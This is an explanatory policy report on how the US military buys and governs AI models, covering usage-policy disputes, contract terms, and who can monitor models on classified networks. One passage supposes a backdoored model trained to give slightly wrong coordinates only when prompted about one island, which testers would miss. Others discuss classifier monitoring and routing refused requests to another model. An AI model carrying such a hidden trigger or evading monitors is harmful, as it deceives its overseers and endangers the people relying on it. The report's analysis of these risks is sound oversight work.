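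xAI may therefore have trained a special Grok for classified networks. It reached an agreement to put Grok on them in February 2026, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026), at a time when Claude was the only model available there. The published announcements don't establish whether the promised models exist, or whether "optimized" refers to fewer refusals, better knowledge of military subjects or just lower running costs. Because parts of the prototype agreements remain secret, the companies may also have done retraining that they have not announced.

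Gemini, the portal's third assistant, shows how far a developer can adapt a product without changing the model. The CDAO described it as using retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a set of documents and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt before the model answers. The product also checks answers against Google Search. A logistics officer can get answers based on current regulations that weren't in the model's training data. Retrieval gives the model more information for that answer but doesn't change the refusals it learned in training. Answers can still be wrong if the software retrieves the wrong passage or the model misinterprets the right one.

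### The demand for ideological neutrality

The US government also sets requirements for what models say. *Executive Order 14319* (2025), "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and admit uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. The second, ideological neutrality, requires that a model not bend its answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

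President Trump's order gave examples of the behavior it was meant to stop. One image model had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for people of other races. The second example is a refusal, so the two kinds of demand overlap. A model that refuses a request from one side of a political question but accepts the matching request from the other is biased even if every answer it gives is accurate.

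The order left the details to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money. OMB issued its guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts for language models, and to add them to existing ones where practicable. Before buying, an agency must ask the vendor for at least four things:

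- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of the model, its training or its data, of the kind developers call a model card, system card or data card
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

An agency that wants more information can ask how training affected the model's factual accuracy, what standing instructions the model gets and which outputs the filters block. It can also ask whether the developer altered the model to comply with another government's rules, and whether a reseller has fine-tuned it since. OMB told agencies to avoid demanding the model's parameters if they could. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

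Agencies can also ask for a vendor's own bias tests. OMB's example is the prompt pair, two prompts that are identical except for their political side. A tester might ask for the best case for a tax cut and the best case for a tax rise, then compare the length, tone and quality of the answers. This measures evenness fairly well on questions where both sides deserve consideration. It is less useful where the facts favor one side, because an accurate model would give uneven answers and the two principles would conflict.

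Hickok (2026), who reviewed the guidance for the legal site Lawfare, criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Vendors have a reason to choose tests they will pass. The government could run the tests instead, as the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed in a draft contract clause released in March 2026.

Under GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), agencies could test a vendor's model at any time with their own benchmarks, without revealing them. Secret tests are harder to train for, but they would have kept companies from contesting findings of bias. After objections from industry, GSA issued a revised draft in June. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the government would now have to give the vendor written notice, enough information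 to understand the finding and a chance to fix the problem before charging the vendor for removing the model. The revision also dropped wording that singled out diversity, equity and inclusion.

GSA's March draft, which covered purchases by civilian agencies, also stated that a model "must not refuse" to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of a company's "discretionary policies". It specified that the company did not have to retrain the model or alter its parameters. A model could therefore have kept its trained refusals, and the CDC's trouble with Claude might well have continued. The refusal ban was part of a broad license to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The June revision narrowed that license to the work described in each contract.

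### The exemption for national security systems

The executive order told OMB to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, and OMB exempted them completely but encouraged agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. Federal law defines these systems as those that handle classified information or serve intelligence work, military command or weapons. Routine administrative uses, such as payroll, generally don't count. Claude Gov on a classified network is therefore exempt. Whether ChatGPT Mil is exempt is less clear, because staff use it for paperwork, but on a platform approved for sensitive military information.

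OMB said other policies already governed these systems, including the Department's own strategy for responsible AI. Within a month, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy. Defense One (2026) reported that the new strategy didn't mention the ethical use of AI and cast suspicion on the idea of AI responsibility. But the strategy included its own neutrality rule, so the exemption made less difference than it first appeared to.

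Hegseth's rule bars models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". His memo, as quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, also directs the CDAO to create benchmarks for objectivity within 90 days, by April 9, 2026, and to make them a primary criterion in choosing models. A critic in the same article agreed that military AI needs to be accurate but asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends targets.

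That question is hard to answer with a benchmark, because a test of objectivity needs an answer key, and none exists yet for a forecast of what a rival government will do next month. The Department could use old cases with known outcomes, but a model may have read about those outcomes in training. It could instead ask its own experts to write the correct answers, but developers would then have a strong incentive to train their models to agree with those experts, which might make the models less useful for catching the experts' mistakes.

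In June 2026, President Trump extended a ban on AI bias to all national security agencies in a memorandum, NSPM-11. According to LexBlog (2026), it bars them from developing or using AI to "embed ideological bias" or to censor free speech. The ban applies directly to the agencies, whereas the 2025 order works mainly through the terms that agencies put in vendors' contracts. The memorandum would also forbid officials, at least on paper, from asking a developer to slant a model toward their own politics.

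The memorandum also directs agencies to adapt the best commercial and open-source models for their missions, but it limits what a developer can do to a model after delivery. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), no company may, without prior approval, disable, degrade or modify an AI system on which US forces depend. The rule protects commanders from unexpected changes to a model. It also means that a developer that finds it has trained too many refusals out of a government version needs the government's permission to restore them.

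## What the customer is allowed to do with the model

The usage policy determines which requests the customer may make, even if retraining has changed which ones the model will answer. At the start of 2024, the developers' published policies ruled out much military work. By May 2026, eight companies had agreed to supply AI to the Department's classified networks for "lawful operational use", and the public knew little else about the terms of these agreements.

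### How the companies loosened their policies

OpenAI changed its policy first, in January 2024. The old policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The new one dropped "military and warfare" but still banned developing or using weapons. Because it excluded certain uses rather than military customers as a whole, OpenAI could now sell the Department help with paperwork or cyber defense.

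In November 2024, Meta lifted its ban on military use of Llama for US national security agencies and for contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir. Days earlier, news broke that researchers linked to the Chinese military had built a tool on an older Llama model without Meta's permission. Because anyone can download Llama, the ban had mainly restricted organizations that follow licenses, including the US government's own suppliers.

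Google's February 2025 change to its AI principles concerned its own conduct more than its customers'. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, the company had listed AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The 2025 version has no such list. It promises human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law, which leaves Google to judge each project.

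Anthropic kept its public policy and wrote exceptions to it. In June 2024, it announced that some carefully selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis. Its examples were fighting human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and warning of possible military action early enough for diplomats to respond. These agencies still could not use Claude for disinformation campaigns, weapons design, censorship or malicious cyber operations.

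By January 2026 the exceptions had grown to cover offensive cyber operations and, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found, some intelligence collection. Collection goes further than analysis because the agency uses the model to gather new information, not just to read what it already has. The permission for cyber operations is a bigger departure, since the exceptions Anthropic announced in 2024 covered only analysis, though the company could argue that a lawful attack on an enemy's network is not "malicious". Judge Lin's order gives no date for either change. Throughout, the Department's terms banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

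### The "any lawful use" clause

In fall 2025, the Department demanded that its staff, contractors and subcontractors be allowed "all lawful uses" of Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth made the demand a general rule. His AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026) requires models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. LexBlog noted at the time that the Department had not released the language, and read the memo as allowing no usage limits beyond those in statute. In a speech on January 12, Hegseth said the Department would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars" (quoted in Hendrix,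 2026, *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*).

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the developer would have no contractual ground for objecting to a lawful use, whereas under Anthropic's terms a lawful use could still breach the contract. The clause does not authorize anything that the law forbids.

Hegseth described the "all lawful use" clause as a matter of principle, but procurement law doesn't require it. According to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), the restrictions a vendor can impose depend on how the agency buys and what the two sides negotiate. The article calls the idea that a contractor can never restrict government use a fundamental misunderstanding of procurement law. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *A Tale of Three Contracts* (thezvi, 2026) describes explicit "all lawful use" wording as atypical in defense contracts.

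Much depends on what counts as law. Congress has passed few statutes about military AI, and most of the limits are the Department's own policies, which it can change. The same memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive requirements that don't come from statute, and it listed testing and certification among the possible blockers. The Department could therefore allow a use that its policy forbade a month earlier, without a vote in Congress or a change to the contract.

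The Department's own lawyers make the first judgment about whether a use is lawful, and a court may never review a secret use. Mowshowitz read OpenAI's public statements as trusting the Department to make that judgment.

### The deals of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Department announced its largest group of agreements under this standard. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DW counted seven companies, omitting Oracle, and noted that the Department had left out Anthropic because of the dispute over its restrictions. The eight listed companies will deploy their technology at Impact Level 6, the Secret level, and at Level 7, which probably means Top Secret.

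The announcement gave no contract terms beyond "lawful operational use". Senator Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Hegseth on July 6 asking for the full text of all eight agreements (Warren, 2026). She asked whether the terms were identical, whether the Department had offered any company narrower language than it had offered Anthropic, and why it had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. She cited a press report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic to give up its restrictions.

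She set a deadline of July 20. By September, The Intercept had obtained OpenAI's contract for classified networks and was still waiting for the government to produce the other developers' equivalents. In October, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) could conclude only that the deals appeared to give the Department more control over how it used the models. Some of the eight may therefore have negotiated limits of their own.

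### The clause for civilian agencies

Civilian agencies nearly got the same clause in the General Services Administration's March 2026 draft, although GSA also proposed letting an agency and a vendor revise the license terms for a particular order. The June revision dropped the "any lawful" wording, a change the law firm PilieroMazza called a significant narrowing of the government's rights.

GSA's final AI contract clause, which took effect on October 19, 2026, covers chatbots, AI agents and similar products that handle government data. Wiley (2026) reported in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause takes precedence over conflicting company policies and terms of service, including the "click-wrap" terms that users accept on a screen. A vendor can therefore no longer rely on its standard usage policy to keep a restriction that conflicts with the clause.

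### OpenAI's published terms, phrase by phrase

OpenAI published parts of its classified-network contract, so readers can check how an "all lawful purposes" agreement works. It posted one passage on February 28, 2026, the day after reaching the deal, and a second on March 2. OpenAI chose which passages to publish, and Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had released its whole contract. The wording may also have changed, since Warren asked in July whether the February language still applied.

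The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", as long as each use fits applicable law, the Department's operational requirements, and "well-established" safety and oversight protocols. The reference to applicable law adds nothing to "lawful". The Department sets its own operational requirements, so they hardly restrict it. The protocols might restrict it, but the passage doesn't name any.

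**Autonomous weapons.** One of OpenAI's stated red lines is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is narrower, barring the Department from letting the system "independently direct" such weapons only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

There are few such rules. Warren pointed out that no law prohibits the Department from using lethal autonomous weapons. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Judgment is a looser requirement than control. If a commander studies an area, concludes that every radar in it is hostile, and launches a drone that finds and strikes radars by itself, the commander has exercised judgment, but nobody controls the individual strikes. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for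 Justice, told Hendrix that the Department has not banned fully autonomous weapons and has only set up a process for senior leaders to review and approve them. The clearest case where US policy requires human involvement is the use of nuclear weapons, for which Congress has endorsed the principle of requiring "positive human actions".

The word "independently" narrows the ban further, because a model that identifies and ranks targets for an officer is not directing a weapon independently, even if the officer approves each target within seconds.

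The Department may not let the system take over other high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval "under the same authorities". OpenAI's summary describes this as a red line against automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But the contract forbids such a score only if an existing rule requires a person to approve it.

Directive 3000.09 requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions before any use of AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. This requirement assumes that the Department may use AI in such systems once they pass.

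**Intelligence work.** When the Department handles private information for intelligence purposes, it must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, as well as two surveillance-related statutes, Executive Order 12333, and Department directives. All of these already bound the Department. The executive order, issued in 1981, governs much of the intelligence collection abroad, and a president can rewrite it without Congress. In Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026), critics argued that existing authorities allow some of the surveillance that OpenAI said it had prohibited.

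The same passage rules out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, so monitoring with some constraint, such as a supervisor's sign-off, seems to be allowed. The passage also bars domestic law enforcement except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other law. That act keeps the military out of civilian policing except where Congress has authorized it, as it has several times, so the contract repeats the current rule.

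On March 2, after criticism, OpenAI and the Department added a rule that nobody may "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". The word "intentionally" means the rule covers an analyst who sets out to watch an American, but not incidental collection, in which an agency monitoring a foreign target also picks up Americans' messages. Toh explained that this is common because communications between Americans and people abroad run through global networks that military intelligence can tap. The word also makes a breach harder to prove, because someone would have to show what the analyst meant to do. "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so the rule probably wouldn't protect a foreign student living in Ohio.

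A second sentence records that "the Department understands" the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring of Americans, including by buying or using commercial personal data. This is the strongest part of the published text, because it goes beyond existing law. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army whom thezvi quotes, welcomed it but described how a determined government lawyer might get around it:

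- Surveillance law uses "surveillance" for intercepting communications, so the lawyer could say that analyzing purchased records is not surveillance.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, so a single search of old records might be neither.
- "The Department understands" could be weaker than a plain statement that the contract prohibits something.

The first of these arguments looks weak. If analyzing purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the reference to commercial data would have no effect, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract pointless. The second argument is more troubling because the reference would still have some effect under it. The customer could not use purchased data to follow one person, but could use it to search for everyone who was at a particular place on a particular day.

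OpenAI also said the Department had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The contract language OpenAI quoted does not include this promise, so outsiders can't tell how the contract defines an intelligence agency.

### Whether the contract freezes today's law

OpenAI said that the Department would have to follow current surveillance and weapons standards even if the government later changed them, because the contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today".

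The published wording doesn't clearly freeze the law and policy as of a fixed date. It refers to "applicable law" and "Department policy" without dates, and those phrases ordinarily mean whatever law and policy apply at the time of use. The contract does cite Directive 3000.09 with its date, January 25, 2023, but in the sentence about testing, not the one about human control. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, concluded from Supreme Court precedent and a leading treatise on contracts that OpenAI's reading appears to be incorrect. The government can promise not to use a product in ways that a later law allows, but a careful drafter would make that promise explicit by writing "as in effect on February 28, 2026".

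If OpenAI is right anyway, freezing the law would protect against later loosening. If the Department replaced Directive 3000.09 with a weaker policy, OpenAI could still insist on the testing that the 2023 version requires. This possibility is not far-fetched, since Warren asked in July whether the Department planned to modify the directive.

But freezing the standard also preserves the gaps in current law. If no rule today requires human control over a certain kind of weapon, the frozen standard doesn't require it either, and it doesn't restrict surveillance methods that current statutes don't mention. If Congress later tightened the law, the new statute would bind the Department whatever the contract said. The frozen contract therefore adds protection only if the government weakens a rule that exists now.

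OpenAI said it would run its own safety software on a cloud-only system, in addition to relying on the contract's wording. Tillipman (2026), a procurement law scholar, argued that this control might restrict the Department more in practice than the contract terms Anthropic wanted.

### The arguments over the two restrictions

Anthropic defended the restriction on weapons mainly by arguing that its models were not reliable enough. Language models sometimes produce answers their developers did not intend, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. In emails to the Department, Amodei wrote that training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. In January he said that the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, not from "second-guessing" the Department's operational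 expertise. This argument is strong for current language models, but it would no longer apply if a future model proved reliable enough.

Reliability was also a reason for the restriction on surveillance, because Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the main argument, which Amodei made to the Department, was that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". More accurate models would make this problem worse, since a reliable system can be used to watch more people. Updating the law would remove the need for the restriction.

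Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* explained that old law may be a poor fit because Congress had less need to forbid mass surveillance when nobody could afford it. The main obstacle to reading everyone's messages used to be the cost of hiring people to do it. A computer could search for a dissident's name, but people could avoid that by not writing the name. An AI model can read for meaning, connect scattered hints and, for example, give every citizen a score for presumed loyalty.

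The Department replied that it did not plan to do these things and that elected officials and the law should set the limits. OpenAI reported that the Department considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans to use AI for it. At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Department. Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, said that the rules and policies of the US military could not be left to one private company.

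Michael also told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said in a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. He objected that this would be unworkable if missiles were already in the air. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, an absolute ban and a ban with exceptions granted by phone both have drawbacks in combat, which the two sides could have reduced by agreeing on exceptions in advance.

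Even if the Department has no plans for either use, accepting the restrictions could cause it two problems. Each of its suppliers might then want its own list of restrictions. And because "mass surveillance" has no standard definition in American law, a commander might avoid a legitimate search for fear of a contract dispute. These are reasonable worries, but the Department agreed to similarly vague language from OpenAI three days after its deadline for Anthropic.

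The claim that the law already governs these uses is weaker. It would be persuasive if the law clearly forbade them. Toh argued that mass surveillance of Americans conflicts with the Fourth Amendment, and that autonomous weapons may be unable to distinguish civilians from military targets as the law of war requires. If he is right, an "any lawful use" clause would forbid both. But he also noted that neither Congress nor the Supreme Court has directly addressed AI surveillance on this scale, so for now the Department can act on its own reading. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* reasonably infers from Hegseth's insistence on the clause that the government thinks domestic mass surveillance is sometimes legal. That view is consistent with what the government told OpenAI only if it meant something different by "domestic mass surveillance"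 there.

The Department has a stronger argument about who should set the limits. A company's limits can change with its leadership or finances, and they bind only its own customers. In *Military AI Policy by Contract*, Tillipman (2026) called "regulation by contract" flexible but profoundly inadequate. Toh and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, who sympathized with Anthropic's worries, also wanted Congress to set the rules. But until Congress does, removing a company's limits leaves the Department to set its own.

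### A test case: buying Americans' location data

Many phone apps record where their users go. Advertisers collect the records, and data brokers sell them to anyone who pays, including governments. Toh explained that brokers don't separate Americans' records from foreigners', so a military buyer gets both.

In 2018, the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. The Court did not consider data that is for sale. In a January 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Department, said it did not think the ruling required a warrant for commercial data. The Defense Intelligence Agency was paying for another agency's purchases of phone location data from around the world. It kept Americans' records in a separate database, and its staff had received permission five times in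 two and a half years to search them.

Suppose a military analyst has such a dataset and a frontier model on a classified network. The table gives the most likely result of three requests under three sets of terms. No court has tested any of these readings, and the first column assumes that the Department's view of the law is correct.

| What the analyst asks for | "Any lawful use" alone | OpenAI's terms of March 2 | Anthropic's restriction |
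|---|---|---|---|
| One named American's movements over a month | Permits it | Forbid it | Unclear, because watching one person may not be "mass" surveillance |
| Every phone that was at a certain mosque and later at an airport | Permits it | Disputed, because a single search may not be "tracking" | Probably forbids it if the search covers a whole city |
| A foreign officer's contacts, some of whom are Americans | Permits it | Probably permit it, because the analyst is not targeting Americans | Unclear, and depends on how many Americans the search takes in |

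The case supports Anthropic's argument about the law. The Defense Intelligence Agency was limited mainly by an internal rule about permission, which it could relax. Five searches in two and a half years is far from mass surveillance, and the Department could fairly cite the number as evidence of restraint. But a model that can compare millions of phones with other records and write a profile of each owner would make much broader searches easier, and no statute clearly stops the agency from approving them.

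The reliability argument matters less here. A false match could lead investigators to an innocent person, but an analyst can check the match before anyone acts on it, whereas it is too late to check a target once an autonomous weapon has fired.

This kind of data also appears to be what the two sides could not agree on. According to thezvi, who relied partly on unnamed private sources, the Department offered late in the talks to drop most of the wording that worried Anthropic, but insisted on being able to analyze large amounts of third-party and public data about Americans. Anthropic was willing to allow work under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which involves a special court, but not this analysis. If this account is accurate, the Department wanted to keep that option open, whether or not it planned to use it. Days later it accepted OpenAI's language on commercial data, perhaps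 because the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" left it enough room for such analysis.

Congress could settle the question for every supplier. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed it. OpenAI's terms, by contrast, apply only to its own models. If those terms prohibit an analysis, the analyst could load the same dataset into another company's model on the same network, under terms the public has never seen.

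## Who runs the model and who can see how it is used

Limits on use are hard to enforce if nobody outside the customer can see what the customer does. Prompts to a public chatbot go to servers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can store the text, scan it for signs of misuse, block the answer and close the user's account. It can also change the filters, or the model itself, for every customer at once.

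A developer's ability to see or stop how its model is used on a classified network depends on the software it installed with the model, who may change that software, and whether any of its staff have clearance to work inside the network. Anthropic can see almost nothing of how customers use Claude Gov. In the service OpenAI has described, the company keeps a good deal of control. An agency that runs an open-weight model needs nothing further from the developer.

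### Claude Gov after delivery

The best evidence is Judge Lin's August 2026 ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. For the technical facts, she relied largely on sworn declarations by two Anthropic executives, who had an obvious interest in the outcome. The government uses the systems they described, so it could have contradicted them, but it did not.

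Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it hands the model to the Department or a main contractor. After that, the company cannot read the prompts or access, alter or shut down the model. The model's parameters stay the same however long it runs, so it does not learn from the documents analysts give it or get worse over time.

To update the model, Anthropic has to train a new one that completely replaces it, whereas ordinary software can be patched by replacing a few lines of code. The cloud providers and the Department then test the new model on prompts that imitate real work, and compare its answers with those of people and with baseline results for models. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests, though it responds to the Department's feedback. The Department decides whether and when to install the new version.

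This gives the Department a lot of control over timing. If Anthropic discovered a serious flaw in a version in use, it could warn the Department and offer a replacement, but the flawed version would keep running until the Department removed it.

Claude Gov's monitor records risk scores for prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Lin did not identify who can. An official with access could sort a month's prompts by score and read the highest hundred, but someone inside the government would have to decide to look, because recording a score does not alert anyone.

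Because the usage limits are purely contractual, Anthropic can learn of a breach only if a person tells it. In the only publicly known case of the company asking about a particular use, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to the use. The Department still cited the question as a reason to distrust Anthropic. Other developers may conclude that asking is risky, which would make this informal way of learning about breaches even less reliable.

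### Whether Anthropic has a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system, or a hidden function that its maker can trigger. In a four-page memo of March 2, 2026, Emil Michael, the Department's chief technology officer, wrote that Anthropic could alter Claude's behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". The memo supported the case for excluding Anthropic, but did not explain how the company would do this from outside a closed network. Anthropic denied the claims in an April court filing and said it had no visibility into deployed models and no "kill switch" for them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026).

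By the summer, government lawyers had stopped defending the claim about deployed models. Lin noted that they offered no evidence that Anthropic could affect a model mid-operation, and she treated this as a concession that the risk was "entirely unfounded". The lawyers also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. The Department had audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended software, but the lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

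Their remaining concern was that Anthropic might hide a change in a future model that testers would miss. Lin replied that the Department tests each version and decides when to install it. That is a good answer for most changes, because tests on realistic prompts would probably reveal a model that refuses too much or makes more mistakes, but it is weaker for deliberate sabotage. If a developer trained a model to give slightly wrong coordinates only when a prompt mentions one particular island, testers who never mention the island would see a normal model. Nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic has done this, and any of its competitors could also do it.

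In September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Department's other designation of Anthropic, partly because training gives a developer control over its model. The majority noted that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude", and that these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The judges answered the argument that there was no kill switch by saying that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", which Bot Mutiny quotes.

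The two courts disagreed about the law, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic cannot reach a copy that the Department has already installed, but it does shape the next version. The Department could avoid that influence by keeping an old version, but it would fall further behind with each new release.

### OpenAI's classified service

OpenAI presented its February 2026 agreement as an improvement on arrangements like Anthropic's, saying that other developers had weakened their guardrails for national security customers and relied mainly on usage policies. That is a reasonable criticism of Claude Gov, which has no active filter, although the model may keep much of the public version's safety training.

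OpenAI described its service as cloud-only, so the model runs in a data center and not on "edge" devices such as drones or vehicle computers. The company runs the safety stack and has full discretion over it. The stack includes classifiers, usually smaller models that label text as acceptable or suspicious. Cleared safety and alignment researchers would be "in the loop", alongside the engineers OpenAI places within the military. OpenAI ruled out supplying models without safety training.

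The classifiers are the biggest difference from Claude Gov. A developer can update a classifier without changing the main model, so it could respond to a newly discovered kind of misuse much faster than Anthropic could train and deliver a replacement model. OpenAI said that running and updating the classifiers would let it "independently verify" that the Department was not crossing OpenAI's red lines.

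That is a lot to expect from a classifier that mostly processes text. A request to summarize a person's movements looks much the same whether the person is a foreign officer or a nurse in Denver. The classifier also can't determine whether a human will review a list of targets before anyone fires. It could flag suspicious requests for a person to examine, but OpenAI hasn't said how many of those requests its researchers review or whether they can see the surrounding case files.

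Secrecy limits what the researchers can do with what they find. Alerts about classified work must normally stay within approved systems, and a cleared employee can discuss them only with people who have the right clearance and a reason to know. An employee who saw a breach might be able to tell a cleared executive and the Department's lawyers, but not the press or most colleagues. OpenAI said it could terminate the contract if the Department violated it. Termination is a drastic response to a single bad request, and the company might have to do so without telling the public why.

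OpenAI may also have less freedom to change the safety stack than it did in February. If the June presidential memorandum's rule against unapproved changes covers classifiers, OpenAI would need the customer's permission before tightening its checks on them.

Keeping the model in the cloud also prevents fewer kinds of autonomous weapons than OpenAI claimed. The company argued that a cloud-only service cannot power fully autonomous weapons, because these need a model on the device. That is true of a drone that must keep working after an enemy jams its radio link. But the D.C. Circuit, drawing on court filings, described a different kind of autonomy, in which a model identifies a target, decides that the conditions for an attack are met and launches a strike. A model in a data center could do all of that if the Department connected it to a launch system, and OpenAI would have to prevent this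 through its filters or its contract.

Outsiders can confirm very little of this. The contract passages OpenAI published cover permitted uses and do not mention the cloud, the classifiers, the safety stack or the researchers. The engineers are better documented because they appear in the amendment The Intercept obtained. The Department has confirmed that OpenAI will supply models for its classified networks. OpenAI's own statements are the only source for everything else. An inspector with a security clearance could check most of it by looking at who can edit the classifiers, where the alerts go and how many have been reviewed.

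### Open-weight models and replaceable suppliers

If a government runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer cannot see how the model is used, even if that use breaches the license. Grogan (2026) sees this independence as the main attraction. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, he argues that a government holding the parameters does not depend on a vendor's policies, its finances or whether its staff can get security clearance. If the developer changes its principles or goes bankrupt, the government's copy still works.

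He is right about the copy, but a government also wants newer models. If a developer stops publishing them or starts publishing worse ones, the agency is stuck with an aging version unless it can train its own. Grogan himself notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions. An agency that downloads one has to consider whether its training included a hidden trigger. Michael raised the same concern about Anthropic, but there is more reason for it with a Chinese model. American open-weight models exist, but a government that will use only those has fewer suppliers to choose from.

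*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) argues more broadly that the state should be able to replace any model supplier, open or closed. The paper defines "decision sovereignty" as state control over six things: which model outputs may inform which actions, which model handles each task, which version runs, what the system refuses, what it logs, and who gives final approval. It argues that having a human approve each decision is not enough if the supplier has determined which options the human sees.

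They worry about ordinary commercial behavior as well as malice. A supplier may update a model in a way that changes its recommendations, or gain bargaining power because it could withdraw. Staff may also slowly adjust their expectations to fit what one product does.

Wei and Shu propose putting a layer of state-owned software between military users and the models. It would convert every model's answers into a common format, send each task to a suitable model, keep the logs and hold any consequential action until an authorized person approved it. It would also let the military return to an earlier version of a model if an update went wrong. The military would plan a reduced way of working for when no approved model is available. Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

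The proposal is sensible as procurement advice, though the paper is conceptual and includes no trial of such a system. Replacing a model is harder than replacing a standard-sized part, because staff learn which instructions work with a particular model and a replacement may fail at tasks the old one did well. An agency would therefore have to keep testing alternatives on real work for switching to be a credible option.

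The design would also weaken every developer's safeguards. If the state's software can send a task to whichever model is available, it can send a request that one model refused to another that will answer it. Wei and Shu want the state to make that choice, and they treat the state as a single actor with a legitimate purpose. But giving an agency control of the refusals and the logs removes an outside check on misuse of its powers.

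### One request in four setups

Suppose a military analyst has the names of forty US residents and a file of their phone locations, addresses and purchases that the Department bought from a data broker. She asks a model to profile each person, including where they worship, whom they meet and which political events they attend. The ACLU and CDT (2026), two American civil liberties groups, warned in a brief supporting Anthropic that using AI on the government's enormous datasets could invade privacy, discourage speech and make discriminatory profiling easier.

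The table assumes that each developer's account of its own system is accurate.

| Setup | What could refuse or block the request | What would record it | Who could intervene | Who would know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Claude | Trained refusals and Anthropic's real-time safeguards | Anthropic's safeguards, if they flag it | Anthropic, which could close the account | Anthropic, if its safeguards flag it, and the agency |
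| Claude Gov | Any trained refusals that remain | A monitor, as a risk score | The Department, if someone checks | The Department and possibly its contractor |
| OpenAI's classified service | Trained refusals and OpenAI's classifiers | Probably OpenAI's safety stack | The Department and cleared OpenAI staff | The Department and possibly those staff |
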